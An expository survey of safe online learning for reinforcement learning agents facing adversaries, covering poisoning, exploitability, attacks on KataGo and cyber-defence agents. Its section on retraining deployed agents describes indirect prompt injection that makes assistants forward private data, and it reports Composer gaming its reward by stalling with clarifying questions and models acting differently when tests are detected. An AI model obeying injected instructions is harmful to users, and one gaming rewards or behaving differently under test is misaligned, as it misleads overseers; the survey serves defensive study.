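# Safe Online Learning in Reinforcement Learning Agents That Face Adversaries

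## What does it mean for a deployed agent to keep learning, and to get worse?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and poker, to control robots, to match passengers with drivers and to improve coding assistants. In most of these systems, learning ends before deployment. Some agents, though, keep learning from the people and programs they meet, and some of those people and programs benefit when the agent learns the wrong thing. Whether an agent can keep learning under these conditions without getting worse is unsettled. The answer also depends on what "worse" means, because an agent can improve in one sense while declining in another.

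### The agent and its game

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a basic cycle in which an agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network whose weights, or adjustable internal numbers, determine how the agent behaves. An episode is one complete run, such as a game or a conversation, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Many methods discount later rewards, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

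The company Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and can display it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. A policy that maximises reward will therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The agent learns this threshold without anyone programming it in, because it tries varied actions during training, and those that earn more reward become more likely while those that earn less become less likely.

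When several agents act in the same environment, researchers model it as a Markov game, in which the next state depends on all the agents' actions and each agent has its own reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, built such a game from a simulated walking robot. One agent controls part of the body and earns reward when the robot moves forward, while its opponent controls the rest and earns reward when it moves backward.

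To any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment. When they change their policies, the environment seems to change its rules, even if the physics of the robot or the rules of the game stay the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it makes past experience a misleading guide to what will happen next.

### Learning after deployment

An agent is deployed when its trained policy starts making decisions in the setting its developers intended it for. In the usual practice, which *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls "train-then-fix", developers train the policy offline (in simulation, by self-play or from recorded data) and then stop. An agent whose policy no longer changes after deployment is a frozen agent. The backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo both competed as frozen agents. Online adaptation instead changes the policy during deployment,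 using the experience gathered there. Developers who allow this hope the agent will cope with situations its training did not cover, but the policy it runs is no longer the one they tested.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) treats learning as switching among a set of base policies, such as all possible settings of a network's weights. A learning rule picks one of them after each new piece of experience. Some agents eventually stop switching, while others keep searching indefinitely, and a problem counts as continual reinforcement learning when the best agents for it never stop. A technical detail can decide whether an agent stops. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a small network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at each step. The agent eventually settles if the size of the adjustments shrinks to zero,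 and otherwise keeps learning.

Abel and colleagues also prove that any agent can be described as switching among some set of simpler policies. So whether an agent counts as learning depends partly on what one counts as a policy. A rough test is enough for a deployed system. The agent is frozen if nothing that happens in one episode can change how it acts in the next.

A deployed agent can keep learning in different ways, the most direct being to update its weights continually. Behdin and colleagues describe a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021 to assign drivers to passengers. The system uses the outcomes of live matches to revise its estimates of what each match is worth.

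Retraining in batches is slower and leaves more room for inspection. Developers release a checkpoint (a saved version of the policy), collect data on how it performs, train on that data and release the next checkpoint. Jain reports that each step of Tab's training takes one and a half to two hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. In each round, which takes about five hours, Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if it shows no significant regression. The policy is frozen between releases, and an adversary who wants to change it has to get bad data past the tests. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a learning rule, but object that people usually decide when it happens, so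 the agent performs below its potential until somebody notices.

A third option is to leave every network unchanged and adjust only how often the agent uses each policy. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) prepare a small set of different policies before deployment and give them equal weight at the start. At the beginning of each episode, the agent draws one policy at random according to the current weights, follows it for the whole episode and records the total reward. It divides that reward by the probability of drawing the policy, which corrects for trying some policies less often than others, and adds the result to the policy's running total. A policy's weight grows exponentially with this total. The aim is low regret, meaning a small gap between the agent's total reward and what the best single policy in the set would have collected. The scheme needs very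 little computation, and an attacker who corrupts the rewards can at most push the agent towards the worst policy in the set.

Finally, an agent can keep its weights fixed but write notes or records of past episodes to a memory, which it reads back as part of what it observes. Most chatbots do less than this within a single conversation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model it did well in a chat does not change its weights. The text of the conversation can still change what the model does next, and Behdin and colleagues count this as a form of learning, though they consider it an open question whether a limited context can support exploration or the tracing of good and bad results to the actions that caused them. When notes carry over from one episode to the next, anyone who can influence them can influence the agent's later behaviour, so for an adversary's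 purposes the agent adapts online.

### Who the adversary is

The most familiar adversary is an opponent in the same task, such as the other player in a poker game or an agent controlling the other half of a walking robot. An opponent can make only legal moves, but it can still shape what the agent learns, because the agent trains on the experience of playing against it. For example, if an opponent folds too readily for an hour of poker, the agent learns to bluff.

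In the model that Liu and colleagues study, an attacker distorts the agent's observations. At each step, the attacker sees the true state and shows the agent an altered version from a permitted range, such as readings within a small distance of the real ones. The agent chooses its action based on the altered state, but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state. This attack hurts both frozen and learning agents. The attacker doesn't alter the reward, so an agent that adapts still gets accurate feedback on how badly it is doing.

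Poisoning is an attack that corrupts the data or rewards an agent learns from, so that it learns a worse policy or one of the attacker's choosing. Suppose a group of programmers agreed to reject every good suggestion Tab made in a rival company's programming language. Each rejection would record a reward of −0.25, and training would teach the policy to stop making them, even though the suggestions were as good as before. A frozen agent is immune because it no longer learns from its rewards, but in a learning agent the effect can outlast the attack. Behdin and colleagues restrict their argument for continual learning to deployments where a reward signal exists and can be trusted, and poisoning deliberately makes that signal untrustworthy.

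Any of these adversaries can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed adversary does not change its strategy in response to the agent, but it need not be passive or predictable. A chess program that never learns still answers each move, and an adversary that switches tactics on its own timetable is also fixed in this sense, although the agent will experience the switches as non-stationarity. An adaptive adversary changes its strategy in response to what the agent does or learns, so the agent's own learning is one cause of the change it must then learn about. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer et al., 2020) classifies changing environments by the scope of the change and by what drives it; fixed and adaptive adversaries differ in what drives the change.

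Shen and How's experiment measures adaptation and safety separately. Their agent adapts to an unfamiliar opponent whose policy stays frozen. A second opponent starts as a copy of the frozen one and keeps training against the agent as the agent changes. The agent's results against the frozen opponent measure how well it adapts, and its results against the second opponent measure how much safety it loses by adapting.

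### What counts as getting worse

The most obvious sign that an agent is getting worse is a lower return against its current opponent. This is easy to observe but can be misleading. Even a frozen agent can get worse in this sense, because its return falls if the opponent improves. Similarly, an agent can appear to get better only because it meets a weaker opponent.

Exploitability removes the dependence on who happens to be playing. It is the amount a policy can lose, relative to the best guaranteed result, to an opponent that plays perfectly against it. Write J(π, ν) for the expected return of policy π against adversary ν. In the form that Liu and colleagues use for a single policy:

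exploitability(π) = V − (the minimum over ν of J(π, ν)), where V = the maximum over π′ of the minimum over ν of J(π′, ν)

V is the best result that any policy can guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy that achieves V is an equilibrium strategy and has an exploitability of 0. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, V is 0. A player who always plays paper loses every round to an opponent who plays scissors, so their exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. Murphy instead averages the figure over both players, while *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds the two players' shortfalls. Exploitability also depends on which adversaries one allows, since a policy may be safe from small distortions of its observations but vulnerable to large ones.

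An agent's return can improve while its exploitability gets worse, as an invented example shows. An agent plays rock-paper-scissors at random, choosing each move a third of the time. It meets an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. From the results, the agent learns that paper wins more often than it loses.

| Agent's policy | Average return against this opponent | Average return against a perfect opponent | Exploitability |
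|---|---|---|---|
| Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 | 1 |

The agent's return against its current opponent improves at every stage, but its exploitability rises from the lowest possible value to the highest. The table also suggests that how the agent adapts matters, since the mixed policy achieves two thirds of the available gain with one third of the maximum exploitability. An adaptive opponent may have played rock as bait and can switch to scissors once the agent has settled on paper.

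In larger games, nobody can compute exploitability exactly. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) estimate that one popular form of two-player poker has about 10^160 decision points. They instead freeze the policy, train a new opponent to beat it, and measure how much that opponent wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the trained opponent may miss the best attack.

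Timbers and colleagues also show how much ordinary match results can mislead. In Leduc poker, a game small enough for exact calculation, they trained an agent by a standard method and set it against a player close to equilibrium. The agent lost by 0.72 per game. A perfect opponent would have taken about 2.4 per game from it, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than the same opponent would take from a player who acts at random. Exploitability, which measures how much a perfect opponent would win, can also mislead. A strong chess program with a single losing line and a program that always resigns have the same exploitability, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

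Forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability because of later training, may not show up in either of these measures. A neural network stores what it has learned in shared weights, so new training can overwrite old skills. If an agent loses its skill against an opponent it no longer meets, its return will not drop, and its exploitability will not change if some other weakness was already worse. To detect the loss, developers have to keep the old tasks and test the agent on them. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses a similar definition outside reinforcement learning. Bosch had introduced 25 product configurations over five years, and a model that predicts maintenance needs has forgotten if an update for new configurations lowers its performance on old ones still in use.

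An agent can also get worse in ways that its reward does not measure. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Without intervention, the share of interactions in which it edited anything would have dropped steeply. The engineers noticed because they were tracking that share separately, and they changed the reward. They could not have detected the problem from the return, because the reward had taught the model to avoid those edits.

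## How well does training against fixed adversaries protect an agent that stops learning?

Developers who plan to freeze an agent need to find its weaknesses before deployment, because the agent will not correct them afterwards. Their main method is adversarial training, in which the agent practises against attacks designed to beat it. This usually works against the attacks the developers have found. But in most of the systems researchers have tested, an attacker who trains against the finished agent can still beat it, though this often takes more effort than it did before adversarial training.

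### Attack, train, repeat, freeze

In each round of adversarial training, developers first freeze the agent and train an adversary to beat it, then freeze the adversary and train the agent until it wins reliably. They mix in ordinary practice so that the agent doesn't lose its general skill while learning to handle one strange opponent. In iterated adversarial training, they freeze the improved agent, look for a new attack and repeat the process. When finding new attacks takes too many resources, they freeze the agent for the last time and deploy it.

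During training, the agent always learns against a fixed adversary. After deployment, the agent stops learning, but an attacker can keep learning for as long as their resources allow. The agent's protection therefore depends on how well its training against old attacks carries over to new ones designed specifically against its final version.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a favourable setting for this method. The best programs play far better than people, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and one side's win is the other's loss. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium strategy. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

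In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested how far KataGo was from that ideal. They assumed that the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and that the network never changed. Their adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak checkpoints and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

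The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a second adversary against the patched version. The second adversary found a strategy they call the cyclic attack, in which it leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo does not predict the capture in time.

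This second adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman search settings, with under 14% of KataGo's training compute. Anyone could, in principle, beat KataGo by training a better player for longer, but this adversary used far less compute and lost even to amateurs, so it must have been exploiting a specific flaw. It still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, so a great deal of extra search did not make up for the flaw in the network. Human experts also learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

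### Three attempts to defend KataGo

The cyclic attack is easy to explain to a novice. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences against it by training new adversaries against each one.

KataGo's developer had already adopted the first defence. From December 2022, some of KataGo's practice games began from positions typical of the cyclic attack, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The defended network stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that exploited a different weakness with the "gift attack". In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and plays as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. New versions of the cyclic attack also worked against the defended network.

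The second defence was nine rounds of iterated adversarial training. In each round, the agent played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With 256 visits, each new version quickly learned to beat that adversary more than 95% of the time. It could still beat the earlier adversaries because its training data included games from every previous round.

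For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why KataGo misjudged large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professional players, but it had the same weakness.

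| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style agent's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from cyclic positions, May 2024 version | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of iterated training | New adversary, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
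| Same agent | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Same agent | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack's 91% win rate shows that defending against one kind of attack can leave an agent open to a quite different one. The researchers estimate that this version of KataGo is superhuman at 64 or more visits, and it was playing well above that threshold when it lost.

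The 81% comes from a separate test of the nine-round agent. Tseng and colleagues took an early checkpoint of the original adversary, from before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the final agent. The new adversary needed less than 5% of the agent's training compute to find another cyclic attack, so nine rounds of training had not protected the agent even against the one family of attacks they targeted.

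At 4,096 visits, the same adversary won only 4% of games, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against undefended KataGo at that setting. So the training made the agent harder to attack, provided it had time to search. But the adversary from the ninth round, which had trained for longer, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. The 4% win rate therefore measured only what one attacker achieved with its training budget.

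Tseng and colleagues found that the agent needed little computing to learn to beat any particular fixed attack, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. To a person, the different cyclic attacks look nearly the same and are about equally easy to avoid, but the network seemed to need separate training on each. A frozen agent might become safe if developers could find attacks with less computing, or if training on each attack protected against more of the others. The researchers also suggest defending the agent by updating it while adversaries are learning to exploit it, so it would no longer be frozen.

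### A pool of attackers in cyber defence

A result from cyber defence is more encouraging. Miles's poster *AI vs. AI*, from the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, describes agents that defend simulated computer networks. The defence company BAE Systems trained them with a version of the double oracle method. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) extends this method so that several learning algorithms can supply new agents.

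The method keeps a pool of attackers and a pool of defenders. The researchers play every attacker against every defender and use the results to calculate an equilibrium mixture for each side, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among the policies in its pool. They then train a new policy for each side to do as well as possible against the other side's mixture, and add it to that side's pool. Training against a mixture makes it harder for a defender to succeed by overfitting to one opponent. The final defence is also a mixture with fixed probabilities, although a deployed system could keep adjusting them.

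To measure exploitability, the researchers train one more attacker against the finished defence:

measured exploitability = the new attacker's payoff − the payoff of the existing mixture of attackers

In CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated company network, this figure fell from 39.52 to −12.50. In another simulator, PrimAITE, it fell by 81%, from 0.01938 to 0.0036. The two simulators score payoffs differently, so the figures can only be compared within each simulator.

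True exploitability can't be negative, since an attacker can always keep doing what it did before. The figure of −12.50 means that the new attacker did worse than the existing ones. Perhaps the defence had no weakness left to find, or perhaps one remained and the learning algorithm was not good enough to find it. So a negative figure doesn't establish complete success, although Miles treats it as the desired outcome.

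Later work on a different network simulator, CAGE Challenge 4, shows how much this depends on the attacker. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) attacked frozen defenders that had previously faced almost only scripted opponents. One defender averaged a return of −941 against the standard scripted attacker. An attacker trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, did less damage, and the defender's return rose to −315. By the poster's formula, this defender would also have had negative exploitability. But its return fell to −2,242 against a fairly small language model that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to plan attacks.

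The poster's CAGE Challenge 2 test also used attackers trained with PPO. BAE's defenders may not share the weakness, because they trained against a growing pool of attackers and the defenders in *Trident* did not. Still, a low exploitability figure is convincing only if the attacker used to measure it can find weaknesses in comparable agents.

### Retraining deployed agents against new attacks

AI companies face the same problem with assistants that read emails and browse the web. An attacker can hide an instruction, such as one to forward private files, in a page or message, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Companies now use automated methods to find such attacks, train the agent to resist them and release a new checkpoint.

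*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 2.5 model against prompt injections. The researchers tested the retrained model on nearly 1,800 prompts containing attacks developed against its predecessor. These attacks worked 92% of the time on the older model and 18% on the new one. But when the researchers used their attack methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the most successful method worked 53.6% of the time in a test with emails and 94.6% in a test with calendar events. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks.

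Adding a warning to the prompt helped much more in the calendar test. When the prompt told the model not to reveal private information, the attack success rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate for the older model was 10.8%, so the retraining also helped. However, a blanket warning can get in the way when users want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust, as they sometimes do.

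OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster training cycle for the company's browsing agent. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker writes a hidden instruction, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it several times before producing a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently beat it. One such cycle led to a new checkpoint for all Atlas users. The cycle can also include techniques that OpenAI sees real attackers using.

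Like Composer, the agent is frozen between releases, but this cycle gives it some of the benefits of learning after deployment, with less risk of a corrupted reward. That risk is lower because OpenAI plants the malicious instructions in the simulation, so it knows which instructions the agent should ignore, and strangers on the web do not grade the agent's responses. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Six months later, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that outside researchers had again bypassed the safeguards of Atlas and other AI browsers.

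Simulations need to be realistic, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of imitation websites on which the company tests Chrome's browsing agent. The web addresses look real, but the system intercepts the agent's requests before they reach the internet. According to Mediasat's *Google создала изолированный интернет для проверки ИИ-агентов Chrome* (2026), the system generates more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, over 30 times as many as an engineer could produce by hand.

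However, training on more attacks does not necessarily protect an agent better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment with two automated attack tools and one small language model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection followed the attacker's instructions in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The sample was small and the tasks were deliberately difficult, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words, which would be the same lack of variety in training seen in Go.

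Some defences hold up better against attackers who adapt. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking and a defending language model against each other. The researchers then ran established attack methods directly on the finished defender. On one of the two models they used, the success rates of two methods that write readable prompts fell from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. The success rate of a third method, which was outside the defence's main focus, fell from 62% to 25%.

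*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites attacks until they get past a given defence, gives a reason to doubt that retraining alone is enough. Each time developers train a detector on these attacks, an attacker can run the same search against the new detector. The most robust defences in the benchmark's tests limited where the agent could get the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a payment agent might accept an account number only from its user, however persuasive a web page was.

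### The case for freezing, and the case against

These results show that freezing an agent does not make it safe from attack. But freezing means that people use the same agent that developers tested, and that attackers cannot teach it anything. Developers can study its failures before release and know that it won't learn new ones.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) offers some evidence that learning under attack can do more harm than the attack itself. In its experiments, an attacker removed some of the legal moves of an agent playing Leduc poker. An agent that trained normally and faced the attack only in testing lost 0.58. When the agent kept training under the attack, its loss settled at 2.65. The experiments used self-play, so the opponent was also learning, which probably increased the loss. In a related comparison, the loss from the attack was 0.975 in self-play and 0.841 against a fixed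 opponent.

Sometimes it is impractical for an agent to keep learning after deployment. Miles points out that military cyber defenders may have to work where poor connectivity and security rules limit live retraining. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) note that current methods need thousands or even millions of practice rounds, each from a known starting state, and nobody can reset a working company network that often. They would like agents to adapt by themselves, but propose rapid retraining in simulation as an intermediate step.

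The main disadvantage of freezing is that it gives attackers a stationary target. Someone who can run a copy of the agent can practise against it in private, and an attack that works once will probably keep working until the developers release a new version. The environment may also change even if no one attacks. Behdin and colleagues base their case for continual learning on four sources of non-stationarity:

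- The agent's own actions change its environment. A recommendation system can alter its users' tastes, and Lyft's matching system moves drivers around a city.
- The environment changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons, new regulations or worn machinery.
- People change what they want from the agent, and so the reward changes.
- The agent meets situations that its training did not include, because the world is more complex than any finite training could cover.

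Adversaries fit into this list, though not as a separate item. They are a reason to want an agent that can adapt, because adaptive adversaries respond to the agent much as markets respond to automated trading, and an unfamiliar attack is a new situation.

Behdin and colleagues accept that some agents can safely stop learning, such as a checkers program that already plays perfectly. They disagree that fixed policies are generally safer, because a policy that doesn't adapt either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. Their evidence includes Cursor Tab, which showed 21% fewer suggestions after online learning, while users accepted suggestions at a 28% higher rate. At Lyft, online learning added more than $30 million a year in revenue. But neither case study covers users who try to mislead the system, and the argument depends on a reward that can be trusted.

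Suppose that it can't. Under Tab's simplified reward, showing a suggestion is worthwhile if users accept it at least 25% of the time. If saboteurs provide a fifth of all responses and reject everything, a suggestion that honest users accept 30% of the time has a measured acceptance rate of 24%, and Tab learns to withhold it. Honest users lose an average of only 0.05 in reward each time, and an outdated frozen policy could easily do worse. But if the saboteurs concentrate on one rare programming language and provide two thirds of the responses there, a suggestion that honest users accept 70% of the time has a measured rate of 23%. Tab withholds that too, and the average loss is 0.45.

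Even with some poisoning, continuing to learn is better if the agent would lose more by falling out of date than an attacker can make it lose by corrupting the reward. Behdin and colleagues don't estimate either loss for a deployment with adversaries. The answer may also differ between parts of a single system, since an attacker can concentrate false feedback where there is little honest feedback to outweigh it.

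Browsing agents are a harder case because users may not notice when an attack succeeds. An agent could complete its task and also forward a private email to an attacker, leaving the user satisfied. Learning from that user's approval would reinforce the leak. This is a good reason to retrain such agents in simulations, where the developers know what the attacker was trying to do.

In Go, by contrast, an opponent cannot falsify the result of a game, so the agent can trust its reward. But an accurate reward is not enough to make learning safe, since the rock-paper-scissors player who settled on paper had one too.

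## Why does adapting to one opponent expose an agent to others?

An accurate reward measures how well a policy does against the opponents an agent has already met. It gives no information about the next opponent, or about what the current one will do if it changes its plan. To exploit one opponent's habits, an agent must leave the strategy that is safe against everyone, which usually makes it weaker against some other opponent. The size of this weakness depends on how the agent adapts, and in small games the agent can calculate it in advance.

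### The odds in rock-paper-scissors

In the earlier example, the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this opponent, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round on average, while rock earns 0 and scissors −0.25. An agent that always plays paper therefore averages 0.25 a round, but it loses 1 a round to any opponent who switches to scissors.

A cautious agent could play paper with probability p and otherwise pick one of the three moves at random. The random rounds average 0 against any opponent, so the agent gains an average of 0.25p a round against the player who favours rock and loses p against a player who always chooses scissors. With p = 0.2, it gains 0.05 a round against the first and loses 0.2 against the second. Lowering p shrinks both amounts, but the possible loss is still four times the possible gain. If the opponent may have switched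 from favouring rock to always choosing scissors, the agent gains on average only when the chance that the opponent hasn't switched is above 80%.

An opponent can deliberately create the evidence for that belief. Suppose the agent counts the opponent's moves and always plays whatever would have done best against the record so far. Over 40 rounds, the opponent plays rock 20 times and paper and scissors 10 times each, losing up to 10 points on average. When it then switches to scissors, the agent keeps playing paper and loses five rounds in a row before its counts stop favouring paper. An opponent who has kept the same counts can predict when the agent will change to rock, and respond with paper. Within fifteen rounds of the switch, the opponent has won back all the points it gave up. It can go on winning most rounds because it can always work out the agent's next move from the record. Even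 if neither player plans to deceive, two players who both learn this way can end up cycling through the three moves as each responds to the other.

The agent can gain more for the same risk by choosing which move to play less often. If it shifts probability to paper only from scissors, its worst move against this opponent, it gains 0.5 per point of risk instead of 0.25. It can do this until it reaches the mixed policy in the earlier table, two thirds paper and one third rock, which gains 0.17 and risks 0.33. To gain more, it has to play less rock, its only defence against scissors, and each further point of risk then adds just 0.125.

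In some games, an agent can't profit from a prediction about its opponent without risking an equal loss if the prediction is wrong. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins a point from the other if the sides match but loses a point if they differ. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyzes how an agent can use a prediction of the opponent's move that may be wrong. Suppose the agent acts on the prediction with probability λ and otherwise chooses at random. If the prediction is right, the agent earns λ on average, which is 1 − λ less than it would earn if it knew the opponent's move. If the prediction is wrong, it loses λ on average, which leaves it 1 + λ short. The two shortfalls add up to 2 for any λ, and the paper proves that no strategy can do better.

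### Learning from ten episodes

Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, so an agent can use a small payoff table to work out how far it can exploit one opponent before further gains leave it much more exposed to others. There is no such table for a neural network controlling a robot. Shen and How's experiment tests whether such a network can still adapt to one opponent without becoming too vulnerable to others.

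The researchers used two simulated robots, a swimmer and an ant. For each side of the contest, they first trained an ensemble of five policies. At every training step, they drew one policy from each ensemble, had the two play an episode and updated both. Training against varied opponents tends to make policies harder to exploit, so they used the opponents' ensemble as a stand-in for equilibrium play, which they could not compute. They also trained an exploiter to beat the agent's ensemble by targeting its weaknesses. They kept the exploiter's games out of the agent's training data so that it would be unfamiliar when the agent later faced it.

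For the adaptation stage, the researchers froze this exploiter and recorded ten episodes of it playing against the agent. The agent used the recordings to build a model of the exploiter and practised against that model. Meanwhile, a copy of the exploiter kept training against the agent as the agent changed.

The agent chooses the opponent model π that minimises this sum:

D(opponents' ensemble, π) + λ₁ × L_clone(recorded episodes, π) + λ₂ × L_reward(agent's ensemble, π)

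- **D** keeps the model close to the opponents' ensemble. A separate network learns to distinguish the model's behaviour from the ensemble's, and D is larger when the two are easier to tell apart.
- **L_clone** is large when the model gives a low probability to actions the exploiter actually took. Reducing it makes the model imitate this particular opponent.
- **L_reward** is the model's expected reward against the agent, with the sign reversed. Reducing it makes the model look for the agent's weaknesses, so that the agent practises defending them.

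The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. Shen and How derive the first two terms from Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Here, the prior is that the opponent plays well, and the recordings are the evidence.

Two reference agents set the scale for scoring each version of the method. One trained directly against the frozen exploiter, which a deployed agent normally couldn't do, and its performance was defined as 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness. The other continued training against the ensemble alone, and its performance was defined as 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness.

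| Version | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without D | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without L_clone | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Without L_reward | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Without the regularisation term D, both robots adapted better but became far easier to exploit. They were even less robust than the reference agent that had trained against the frozen exploiter itself, probably because ten episodes leave much of an opponent's behaviour unseen, so the agent overfits to its guesses about that behaviour as well as to what it observed. With D, the swimmer still achieved half of the possible adaptation and was as robust as the agent that had ignored the new opponent. Removing the reward term didn't hurt the swimmer, but it cut most of the ant's robustness.

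Adaptation had a drawback for the swimmer, despite its score of 1.01. Shen and How also measured the gap between the two exploiters' rewards, scaled so that the ensemble-trained reference agent scores 0 and the exploiter-trained one scores 1. The gap was 0.27 for the full method and 0.05 for the version that didn't use the recordings.

These scores also depend on λ₁ and λ₂, which the researchers chose by trying several values and looking at the results against both exploiters. A deployed agent has data only on its current opponent, so it cannot check how a future exploiter would do. The experiment therefore shows that good settings exist, but not that an agent could find them by itself. The chosen λ₁ was 1.0 for the swimmer and 0.1 for the ant, so settings that suit one task may not suit another.

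### Risking only what the opponent has given away

When a game is small enough to solve, an agent can follow a rule that limits its losses whatever the opponent does. McCracken and Bowling's *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* introduced ε-safe strategies, whose exploitability is at most ε. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains that their agent raises ε when the opponent plays badly, lowers it when its own risks go wrong, and adds a small, shrinking allowance every round. If the allowance in round t is 1/t, it adds up to about 5 points over 100 rounds and 10 points over 10,000. The average allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but the total grows without limit, so the method is safe only in the limit of endless play.

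Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, do without the allowance. Their agent risks only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it, measured in expectation. One version works like this:

1. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and a balance, k, of 0.
2. Before each round, it finds the best response to its model of the opponent and calculates how exploitable that response is.
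3. If the exploitability is no more than k, it plays the best response. Otherwise, it plays the equilibrium strategy.
4. After the round, it works out the expected payoff of its strategy against what the opponent did, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to k.

In poker, the agent sees what the opponent did with one hand but not what it would have done with others. The rule assumes the opponent would have played perfectly wherever the agent didn't see it play, so the balance includes only mistakes the agent has seen.

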